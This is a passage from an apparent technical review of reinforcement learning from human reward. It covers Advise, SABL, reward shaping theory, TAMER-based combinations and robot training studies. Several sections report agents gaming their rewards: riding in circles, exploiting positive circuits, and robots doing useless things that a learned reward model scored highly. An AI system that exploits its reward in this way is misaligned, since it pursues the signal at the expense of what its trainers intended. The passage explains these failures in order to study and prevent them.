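Two of the researchers trained agents in the video game Minecraft, slowed to a fifth of normal speed. The Deep COACH agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room in 10 to 15 minutes, with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it often stopped on patrol and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH had lapses too, but usually recovered. As with the TurtleBot, the trainers knew the algorithm, and Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to later work.

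### Right and wrong as evidence

A learner can also avoid adding up rewards by treating each signal as evidence about which action is correct, as the action-signalling learner did in the dog-training experiments. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues built an algorithm called Advise that does this with "right" and "wrong" labels. It assumes that the trainer knows the best action but that each label is correct only with probability C.

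Before any labels arrive, an action is as likely to be optimal as not. Each "right" then multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same amount. Only the difference Δ between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters:

probability that the action is optimal = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

For C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

| "Right" minus "wrong" labels | C = 0.55 | C = 0.8 |
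|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.999 |

If only one action per state can be optimal, praise for one action also counts against the others, so Advise multiplies each action's C^Δ by (1 − C) raised to the sum of the other actions' Δs.

Advise works alongside an algorithm that learns from programmed reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability from that algorithm by the probability from the human labels, then rescales the results to add up to 1, so the more certain source has more influence. If Q-learning gives two actions 30% and 70%, and the labels give them 94% and 6%, the agent takes the first with a probability of about 87%.

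Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a program as the trainer. They scored total reward on a scale where 0 is the result of learning without a trainer and 1 is the maximum. With a correct label after every move, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that first converted labels to numbers scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as an agent with no trainer, but one of the other methods fell to −2.87 in Pac-Man. Another method beat Advise in Pac-Man when half the moves were labelled and 80% of those labels were correct.

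Advise also had the correct value of C in these tests. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 although 80% of the labels were correct, the agent learned little from them. Setting C to 1 did no harm in their two games, but they warn that setting it too high can lead to a bad policy when labels are rare.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the test with 26 people, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and marked moves as correct or bad. Agents trained on these labels had higher average scores than agents trained by a program that knew a winning strategy, 462 against 444 on one board and 413 against 372 on the other. Agents without a trainer scored 426 and 354. The researchers had expected the program to be the better trainer, but it marked every departure from its own strategy as bad, including moves that would also have won, while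 the people accepted several ways of winning.

The formula treats each label as independent evidence, but someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, so repeated labels should count for less. Policy-dependent feedback causes another problem. If a trainer praises the dog's detour twice and later punishes it twice, Δ returns to 0, and Advise treats the detour as if nobody had commented on it.

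### What silence means

Cederborg's participants were silent after 30% of the moves, and standard Advise learns nothing from silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015) that silence can be as informative as a key press once the agent knows the trainer's habits. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer rewards correct actions and ignores mistakes, but it suggests that the action was right if the trainer only punishes.

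Their algorithm SABL ("strategy-aware Bayesian learning") describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action that seems right with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ₋. So

P(silence, if the action is correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action is wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

A trainer who mostly rewards might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent thought an action equally likely to be right or wrong, one silence lowers the probability that it is right to 14%. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence raises it to 86%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

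Loftin and colleagues observed these habits in a game where a dog must chase off rats that appear from 12 points around the screen. In 125 of 227 training sessions with volunteers, the trainer mostly rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. Trainers usually responded to both in 93 sessions, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded at all in 3. Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, who favour rewards. Paid workers recruited online responded frequently to both kinds of move in about 86% of their sessions. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

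A trainer's habits are usually unknown in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Where the trainer's key presses have already shown which moves are correct, the agent can check whether silence mostly followed right or wrong moves, and then interpret silence elsewhere the same way.

In the first study with volunteers, SABL agents learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. Agents that averaged numerical rewards did so in 17% of sessions if they ignored silence and in 19% if they counted it as 0, as Cobot did. SABL assumed equal μ₊ and μ₋ in this study, so it ignored silence too, and learning from silence can't explain its lead. One difference is that SABL counted only the last press after each move, which let trainers correct a slip immediately. The second study did test learning from silence. I-SABL agents learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL agents in 23%. Only 26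 people finished training at least one agent, and in most sessions the trainers rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes, which gives I-SABL many silences to learn from.

Misinterpreting a trainer's silence can be worse than ignoring it. Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to teach an agent one of 192 possible behaviours on a 15-by-15 grid, and measured the average number of steps before the agent identified the right one.

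| Trainer's habit | I-SABL | SABL, assuming equal response | SABL, assuming mostly reward | SABL, assuming mostly punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

I-SABL needed only about 15 signals with the trainer who mostly punished, because the trainer had less to punish as the agent improved, and the agent took each silence as confirmation that it was right. These trainers followed SABL's own model exactly, so the figures are a best case for the method.

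Cederborg and colleagues found that counting silence as approval improved their Pac-Man agents, even when they had told the trainers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. This result is weak evidence of what the trainers meant by their silence, because the recorded games contained mostly sensible moves. Labelling every recorded move as good, without consulting any trainer, also worked better than labelling every move as bad. The apparent conflict with Loftin's volunteers, for whom silence usually meant a mistake, may therefore not reflect a difference in what the trainers meant.

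The meaning of silence can also change during a session. One of Loftin's volunteers began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes, then rewarded correct moves only at random as the dog improved. Silence at first meant that the dog had gone the wrong way, but later it often followed a correct move. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's habits are fixed, so it could count the later silences against correct moves the dog had already learned. COACH would not penalise those moves, but it would also have learned nothing from the silences that followed early mistakes.

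## Combining human reward with a programmed reward

Many tasks have a programmed reward that is correct but slow to learn from. In checkers, for example, the reward is usually 0 until the game ends. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes such reward as flawless, because it defines what the agent should do, but poor in information. It describes human reward as rich in information but flawed, because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. An agent that uses both might learn as fast as a TAMER agent at first, then keep improving after a TAMER agent would have stopped.

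In the methods below, the programmed reward alone defines the task. The human reward is there to speed up learning.

### Why adding the two can change the task

The obvious method is to add the two rewards and maximise the total, but if progress towards a goal earns extra reward, an agent can sometimes earn more by repeating that progress than by reaching the goal. Klassen (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and the discount factor γ is 1. To help the bicycle learn, a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns +2 and a move back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely and collect more than it would get for reaching the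 goal.

Klassen recounts that in 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. This is the same problem as a positive circuit, except that the reward came from a program instead of a person.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

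F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that a policy is optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone. Suppose the bicycle's four positions have potentials of −9, −6, −3 and 0, and the goal also has a potential of 0. A move forward between positions still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

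The proof adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the terms in between cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears if the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends. It also disappears in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks, so a designer who uses another kind has to know more about the task.

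Human reward usually fails this test. With γ = 1, the added rewards around any loop must sum to zero. The trainer in the corridor gives +1 for the step from Far to Near and 0 for the step back. The first reward would require Near's potential to be 1 higher than Far's, but the second would require the two potentials to be equal. The virtual dog's six-step lap also fails because it earned +1.20 on average, not zero.

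A trainer who gave exact advantages would pass. On average, the advantage of an action equals R + γV(s′) − V(s), so adding it to the programmed reward gives

2R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The combined reward is twice the programmed reward plus a potential-based term with Φ = V. Neither the doubling nor the added term changes which policy is best. But the trainer assumed here would never praise a robot that always walked straight to the water, and real trainers do praise such a robot.

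### Four ways to use a reward predictor

Knox and Stone let the influence of human reward fade instead of requiring that reward to be harmless. They froze two reward predictors that people had trained in Mountain Car, one typical and one the best of 19, and used each predictor's output Ĥ(s,a) to help a Sarsa(λ) agent learn from the programmed reward. Four of the eight methods they tried were largely effective. Knox and Stone (2012) named these four in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*.

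| Method | Rule | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | The reward the agent learns from |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | The action values, both in choosing and in learning |
| Action biasing | Take the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | Only the choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a); otherwise choose as usual | Only the choice of action |

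The number β sets how much the human reward counts. In the 2010 experiment, β shrank by 2% after each episode, halving about every 34 episodes, except in Q augmentation, where it stayed constant.

Over 500 episodes, action biasing earned the most programmed reward with both predictors, followed by control sharing. With the better predictor, only these two earned more over the whole run than a plain TAMER agent. Most of the combinations that outperformed Sarsa(λ) at the end of the run also performed better than Sarsa(λ) did after 1,000 episodes, so they did more than speed up learning.

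In 2012, Knox and Stone added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, and their performance also suffered least when Knox and Stone varied β. Q augmentation helped, but significantly less. Reward shaping made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best β tested.

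One of the less successful methods in 2010 was based on the theorem. It set each state's potential to the highest reward predicted for any action there, and it had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that human reward mostly shows which action is better in a given state, not which states are better. In the corridor, for instance, the best action has a predicted reward of +1 in both Far and Near, so the two states get the same potential and the robot learns nothing from the potentials about which way to go. Knox and Stone add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about which states are better.

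The starting action values also affected performance. Sarsa(λ) alone did better when they started high, at 0, but the combinations worked better when the values started at about −120. With a high start, the reward predictor makes the agent try the good actions first, and because each step gives a reward of −1, these soon look worse than the untried bad ones.

### Why it is safer to influence only the choice of action

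The corridor shows the difference between adding human reward to the programmed reward and using the human reward only to choose actions. Suppose the robot is in Near, stepping into the water still earns 11, γ is now 0.99, β is 1, and the predictor gives +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back.

With reward shaping, stepping into the water is worth 11 + 1 = 12. Pacing between Far and Near is worth

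0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … ≈ 49.7

so the robot paces. With action biasing, the robot learns its action values from the programmed reward alone. They are 11 for going forward and 0.99² × 11 ≈ 10.8 for going back. It then adds the predictions, gets 12 and 10.8, and walks into the water. The trainer's praise has even helped, because it widened a gap of 0.2 to 1.2.

Action biasing counts the predicted human reward only for the next action, as TAMER does with its discount factor of 0, while the programmed reward keeps a higher discount factor. The agent therefore benefits from the trainer's judgement of each action but does not count the praise it could accumulate by repeating a positive circuit.

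Mistakes in predicted human reward also do less lasting damage with action biasing than with reward shaping. If the predictor favours a bad action, an agent with action biasing will take it too often, but will still learn how much programmed reward it receives for that action. An agent with reward shaping includes the mistaken human reward in its action values and has to unlearn it as β shrinks. Advise, which combines human labels with the agent's action probabilities, also avoids this problem.

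Knox and Stone conclude that methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action, and worse the more they altered the learning of values. Their evidence comes from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and one of the researchers trained the predictor for cart pole.

### Late and missing feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, applied action biasing to deep networks. One network learns action values from programmed reward with a standard method called DQN (deep Q-network), and another learns to predict human reward as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest

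α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

Both weights start at 1. The human weight α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves after about 6,900 steps.

The main tests used a maze and a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. A program acted as the trainer, giving +1 for a move that reduced the distance to the target and −1 for any other. Its feedback arrived up to two steps late, was sometimes missing, and in some tests stopped after 30 episodes. In the maze, adding the feedback to the programmed reward helped when there was no delay, but with delays the agent did no better than one without a trainer. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and stopped improving when the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER performed best, and continued to learn from the programmed reward after the feedback ended.

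The comparison with reward shaping is not quite fair, because DQN-TAMER spread each signal over several recent actions, while the reward-shaping agent credited each signal to a single action. The simulated trainer was also unusually hard to exploit. It gave +1 for moving closer and −1 for moving away, so the agent could not earn a net reward by moving in a loop.

Arakawa and colleagues also had a small robot car learn a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. Software scored a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The car learned the maze even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but the demonstration included no comparison.

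### GUIDE

GUIDE uses reward shaping, which did worst of the four methods in cart pole. Zhang and colleagues add the trainer's ratings at full weight throughout training. They justify this by the quality of the human signal. The trainer's mouse is always somewhere on the scale, so every step gets a rating, and the rating can be mild or strong. They also argue that continuous ratings simplify credit assignment. They assume a constant delay and shift all ratings back by 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the two maze games.

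In the maze games, the agent earns 10 for finding the treasure or catching its opponent and loses 1 per step. An episode lasts at most 15 seconds, so an untrained agent may often receive only penalties. After each trainer gave 10 minutes of feedback, the network simulating the trainer supplied the ratings for another 10 minutes. Zhang and colleagues report that GUIDE's success rates were up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and that GUIDE reached that algorithm's final level in half the time. GUIDE's average across all 50 trainers was still well above that algorithm's results.

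Part of the gain seems to come from exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the treasure maze faster than agents without a trainer, which eventually caught up.

GUIDE's ratings are not potential-based, so the theorem does not rule out positive circuits. The penalty of 1 per step may have prevented them, because a circuit then earns a net reward only if the trainer's ratings average more than 1 per step. A programmed reward that gives nothing until the goal would not prevent them in this way.

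The stand-in network's contribution is less clear. Zhang and colleagues looked at examples of its ratings from new episodes, and they seemed sensible. But the agent was still receiving programmed reward in the second 10 minutes, so it might have improved without any ratings. Shifts in the trainers' standards, the problem that Pref-GUIDE addresses, may also have made the network's ratings less reliable.

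### When the human signal should fade

A fixed schedule assumes that the trainer has finished before the agent starts learning from programmed reward. Knox and Stone wanted to let trainers step in at any time, so they made β depend on where the trainer had recently been active. Each feature of the state and action has a trace between 0 and 1. The trace rises if the feature is present while the trainer is training the agent, and decays otherwise. At each step, β is a constant times the average of the traces, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. If someone has just trained the car at the bottom of the valley, the human reward has a strong influence there and little near the hilltop.

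One of the researchers trained agents this way, starting either at the beginning or after 20 to 25 episodes. Action biasing and control sharing both beat Sarsa(λ) in every condition, and the weakest result was almost twice Sarsa(λ)'s reward. Starting at the beginning worked better than starting later. With only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

Even potential-based rewards need care when they fade. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that multiplying F by a shrinking weight w breaks the guarantee. The weight has to go inside the potential:

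F = γw₍ₖ₊₁₎Φ(s′) − w₍ₖ₎Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and the bicycle moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back, while the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If the designer multiplies F by the weight at the start of each move, the bicycle gains 3 and loses 1.5, so the round trip earns 1.5. With the weight inside the potential, it gains 1.5 and then loses it. The error matters less if the weight soon reaches zero, since the agent then learns from the programmed reward alone.

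A schedule also doesn't adjust to how well the agent is doing. The review describes a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which a "teacher" program adjusts the weights of extra rewards as the agent's ability changes. It improved on hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a real off-road vehicle. This would suit human reward, because a trainer's praise is most useful before the agent can do the task. However, no method in the review's comparison both adjusts the added reward according to measured performance and guarantees that the best policy stays the same.

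Besides deciding when to stop using feedback, designers can ask where a limited amount of it would help most. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, found that the most valuable rewards guided the agent along the best routes or helped it recover after leaving them. They worked with recorded behaviour and programmed rewards, so a live trainer might find it harder to tell when to give such rewards.

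## Robots trained by human reward

Most of the agents described so far were simulated. A simulated agent can fail without damaging equipment, and a computer can run it much faster than real time. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) notes that learning even a simple Atari game typically takes 40 days of play. A robot arm would need 40 real days for that much practice, which would also wear its parts.

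A robot can also hit things, so the trainer needs a way to stop it. The trainer and the robot may have different information, because the trainer watches the room while the robot relies on its sensors. The frog maze didn't have this problem, because the screen showed the trainer exactly which cell the frog was in.

### Five behaviours for Nexi

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to train Nexi, a social robot on a wheeled base. They describe Nexi as the first robot to learn purely from free-form human reward. Two earlier projects had also trained robots with human reward, but one added simulation, programmed reward and demonstrations, and in the other the trainer followed a fixed rule of rewarding every desired action and punishing all others.

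Nexi learned to move in response to an object that the trainer carried around the room. Infrared cameras tracked the robot and the object, and the program used their positions to calculate the object's distance and direction from the robot. Nexi could turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still. It moved slowly, covering about 11 centimetres in a forward step of 1.5 seconds and turning about 21 degrees in 2.5 seconds.

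The trainer held a slide-presentation remote. One button gave +1 and another −1. A third switched learning on and off, and a fourth made the robot stop at once, to prevent collisions.

To predict the reward for turning left, the reward predictor found the past situations most similar to the current one in which Nexi had turned left, and averaged their rewards. With n past examples, it used the nearest √n, rounded down. Before averaging, it multiplied each reward by 1 − d/2, where d measures how much the past situation differs from the current one.

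Suppose Nexi has turned left ten times. The predictor uses the three nearest examples, which earned +1, +1 and −1 and differ from the present situation by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4:

prediction = (0.95 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.8 × 1) / 3 = 0.35

The multiplication pulls predictions towards zero, so a few harsh early punishments do not make the robot avoid an action altogether. When several actions had the same prediction, Nexi repeated its last action. This made it switch actions less often, and a trainer's feedback is most likely to be credited to the wrong action when the robot switches.

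Knox trained all five behaviours himself. The training times come from the authors' copy of *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*. The total includes periods when learning was switched off.

| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Active training (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive to it and stop just in front | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
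| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Turn from side to side unless the object is close in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from the object when it is close behind, as if repelled | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The study shows that one program can learn quite different behaviours from a person's approval, since the algorithm was the same each time and only the trainer's rewards and the way he moved the object differed. It is weak evidence about how long other people would need, because the only trainer, Knox, had invented the method. The fall in training times after the first behaviour is also hard to interpret, because by then Knox had half a day more practice, was using what seemed to be a better training strategy, and had fixed a fault that had ruined several sessions.

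### What the trainer could not see

Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the robot's data about the situation did not match what the trainer saw. Most often, the object left the cameras' range and Nexi kept using the object's last known position without alerting the trainer. For example, if the object dropped out of range while straight ahead of Nexi, the trainer might then carry it behind the robot and reward Nexi for turning towards it. The program would record that reward as praise for turning when the object was straight ahead. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and training then succeeded for the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions.

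The other cause was timing. When the program switched actions, the robot's visible behavior changed only after a delay. A trainer could therefore reward a turn that was still visible when the program had already moved on, and the next action would receive the credit. The researchers made each action last long enough for the trainer to see it and respond.

These failures differ from the trainer errors in earlier sections. The trainer judged what he saw correctly, but the algorithm, though it learned correctly from what it received, linked his reward to different events. A similar mismatch arose with the TurtleBot, whose trainer could not see the colour features on which the robot based its choices.

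Showing the trainer more of the room does not necessarily help the robot learn. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Crick and others in which some people steered a robot using a video feed, while others saw only what the robot sensed. The second group steered worse, but the robot learned better from their examples. Perhaps the people with the video feed reacted to things the robot could not detect, which made their examples harder for it to learn from.

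TAMER also has a safety problem, because the trainer punishes an action only after the robot has begun it. Knox and colleagues were adapting the method so that Nexi could signal what it was about to do, which would let the trainer punish a harmful action before it happened.

### An artificial arm that acts every 5 milliseconds

Nexi made a decision every second or two. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained an artificial limb's controller, which made 200 decisions a second. This is the controller mentioned earlier for its discount factor of 0.99.

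A person controls a powered artificial arm by tensing muscles, and electrodes pick up the muscles' electrical signals through the skin. The signals overlap and vary from person to person, so clinicians often have to recalibrate the arm several times. A wearer who wants a new movement, such as one for zipping up a backpack, usually cannot adjust the controller at home. Pilarski and colleagues wanted to let the wearer train the controller by approving or disapproving of what the arm did.

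Their test used the muscle signals of one able-bodied person to drive a simulated arm. Every ten seconds, the person switched between reaching out, relaxing and pulling back their own arm. The researchers made two recordings of about five minutes each on different days, one for training and one for testing.

Every 5 milliseconds the controller received the angles of the elbow and wrist and two signals, each the difference between a pair of opposing muscle groups. It then chose a speed for each joint at random from a bell curve. Learning changed the centre and width of that curve. As in other actor-critic methods, a critic judged how far each step exceeded expectations:

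δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ moved the centre of the curve towards the speed the controller had just tried, and a negative one moved it away. Unlike a COACH trainer, the person supplied only the reward r, and the program still had to learn the values.

The trainer saw a 3D picture of the arm with the target position drawn over it, and could press keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5; pressing nothing counted as 0. Nobody can judge actions that last 5 milliseconds, so the program let each reward fade over the following steps. Pilarski and colleagues report that learning did not settle without this. But the published formula keeps only 1% of the reward from one step to the next. A reward of 0.5 would fall to 0.005 after 5 milliseconds, which is too quick to cover a human reaction time, so the figure may be a misprint.

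Training covered the wrist and elbow separately, for 100,000 steps each, and then together for another 100,000. The 300,000 steps correspond to 25 minutes of muscle signals but took less than 10 minutes of the trainer's time. Afterwards, both joints stayed on target for most of the test, on both the old recording and the new one. Pilarski and colleagues show this in graphs but give no error rate. For some movements, the arm consistently settled slightly above or below the target, which they attribute mainly to what the trainer had accepted as good enough.

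A controller like this adapts if the wearer's wishes change, but the same mechanism makes it vulnerable to a bored trainer. When the usual reward doesn't arrive, the prediction errors grow, the bell curve widens and the arm starts trying other movements. Pilarski and colleagues warn that prolonged inconsistency in the reward could spoil a good controller. They considered freezing what it had learned, but preferred to look for a way to keep the reward consistent with less input from the trainer.

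A trainer whose hands are busy could give feedback aloud. *Dynamic reward shaping: training a robot by voice* (Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda, 2010) used a person's voice as a source of extra reward for a robot. Despite the subtitle, Knox and colleagues do not count it among earlier projects that used a physical robot. They also point out that its algorithm did not directly account for the delay in human feedback. This omission matters more for speech than for a button, because the trainer has to finish a word before the software can recognise it.

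### Choosing which grasps to rate

If the person rates an attempt after it ends, they no longer have to keep up with the robot. But a robot may need more than a hundred attempts, and rating them all would be tedious. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had a program choose which attempts the person should rate.

Their robot was an arm with a five-fingered hand, and its task was to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. It had no camera and no information about the object. Learning proceeded in rounds:

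1. The robot tried 15 grasps with different settings of the hand's 15 joints, and recorded the force at each fingertip.
2. The reward predictor looked for the grasp most likely to beat the best one so far, judging by the fingertip forces.
3. If nobody had rated that grasp and the prediction was uncertain enough, the robot repeated it for the person, who rated it between −1000 and +1000. The predictor learned from the rating and looked for another candidate.
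4. Otherwise the questions stopped. The robot used the predicted rewards to adjust its choice of grasps, and began the next round.

The predictor was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. (The next section describes another use of it, with spoken dialogue systems.) It assumes that similar outcomes earn similar ratings. When it has only one rated grasp to go on, the formulas are short. Let k be the similarity between the rated grasp and a new one, from 0 to 1, and let β be the variance of the noise in the person's ratings. If the uncertainty about a completely unfamiliar grasp is 1, then

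predicted rating = rating × k / (1 + β)

uncertainty = √(1 − k² / (1 + β))

The program asks for a rating if the uncertainty, divided by the typical size of the noise, √β, exceeds a threshold. On the real robot, Daniel and colleagues set the threshold to 3. If β were 0.04, the program would then ask for a rating whenever the uncertainty exceeded 0.6.

| Similarity to the rated grasp | Predicted rating | Uncertainty | Uncertainty divided by noise | Ask the person? |
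|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.0 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 1.8 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 4.4 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 | yes |

The threshold prevents the program from asking about differences that the person's inconsistency could explain. In a simulated reaching task, raising the threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions and moderately affected performance.

Daniel and colleagues ran the grasping experiment three times, with 150 attempts each. The robot learned a stable grasp that kept the box upright every time, and requested only 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third run needed more because a joint in the thumb failed after about 80 attempts. The grasps the robot had learned stopped working, so it tried others, which produced forces that were new to the predictor. Requests for ratings jumped, and the robot found another way to hold the box.

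For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple reward based on a target for the total force across the fingers. With this reward the robot usually learned to pick the box up, but not to keep it upright, which is hard to specify in terms of force. The researchers call this reward naive, so a better one might have worked as well as the human ratings. In a further run, they reused the ratings from the first run but replaced the box with a wooden pestle. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably without any new ratings.

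Daniel and colleagues argue for asking people to rate a grasp with a number, rather than pick the better of two, because a comparison conveys only one bit of information. According to a review by the psychologist George Miller, people can distinguish roughly 3 to 15 levels on a single scale, which is equivalent to 1.6 to 3.9 bits. The argument depends on people using the levels consistently, and the Gaussian process accounts for inconsistency only as random noise.

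They also compared ratings with demonstrations in a simulated task where a movement had to pass through two given points. After five interactions with the trainer, demonstrations scored higher (994.1 against 970.7), but after 20, ratings were slightly ahead (999.1 against 996). The demonstrations were deliberately imperfect, which favours ratings, but the result fits the idea that demonstrations provide more information at first, while ratings can help the robot surpass its trainer's skill.

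Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2015) later added a new rule for choosing which attempts to ask about and tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

### Drawing the reward over a video

One rating per attempt does not show where a long attempt went wrong. Cabi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, asked people for a reward at every moment, using a method they call reward sketching. The person watches a video of the robot and draws a curve beneath it, which rises as the robot gets closer to completing the task and falls as it gets further away. The curve runs from 0 to 1, with a green zone at the top for moments when the robot has succeeded. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

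The robot was an arm above a basket of objects, and it acted ten times a second. People sketched rewards for 894 episodes of lifting a green block, 1,201 of stacking the green block on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. A neural network learned from these sketches to predict the reward from camera images, then labelled all the laboratory's recordings, which included 193 hours of work with blocks and 191 hours with soft objects. An episode lasted at most 20 seconds, so the 1,201 stacking sketches covered less than seven hours of video.

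The people who drew the curves largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better, but not on how high to draw them. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the network to put moments in the right order. If one frame's sketched reward exceeds another's by more than 0.2, the network's prediction for it should be higher by at least 0.1. Suppose one person draws 0.3 for the approach to the block and 0.6 for the grasp, while another draws 0.1 and 0.8. If the network predicts 0.50 and 0.55, the error is the same for both people:

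error = 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.05

A second rule preserved the only reward level people had to agree on, the threshold for success. Frames with a sketched reward above 0.85 count as successes, and the network should give them at least 0.9 and all other frames at most 0.7.

The robot then learned from the labelled recordings without moving, an approach called batch reinforcement learning. Reward for progress also avoids one kind of positive circuit. A robot that holds the stacked block until the episode ends keeps earning the highest reward, so it gains nothing by taking the stack apart and starting again. This depends on episodes of fixed length and on accurate predictions. In early rounds the predictions were often inaccurate, and the robot learned to do useless things that the network scored highly. Cabi and colleagues call these errors "delusions". Each time, a person sketched rewards for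 some of these episodes, and the researchers retrained the network and the robot. Two or three rounds were usually enough.

The table shows how often the final policies succeeded with familiar blocks, more difficult blocks, and green objects the robot had never encountered.

| Recordings used for training | Lifting: familiar / difficult / new | Stacking: familiar / difficult / new |
|---|---|---|
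| All | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| All except random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only the task itself | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |

Each percentage comes from ten starting positions, so a ten-point difference is a single attempt. Even with so few attempts, the bottom row clearly shows that the robot almost always failed without recordings from outside the task. Leaving out only the random movements did much less harm, mainly in lifting new objects, where success fell from 50% to 20%. The robot could learn from these extra recordings only because the network had labelled them. The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

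Besides giving reward, people had helped the robot by steering its arm remotely in thousands of episodes, and the stored recordings included these episodes. Most were partial interventions.

Sketching also works while the robot is learning. In another experiment, the arm had to insert a USB key into a port. The researchers started with 100 sketched demonstrations, and a person added about 65 sketches during training. Across three repetitions, the average success rate passed 80% within eight hours. Cabi and colleagues expect the method to fail for tasks in which the right speed matters, or for cyclical tasks such as walking, where people cannot easily say which of two moments in a stride is further along.

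### Faces

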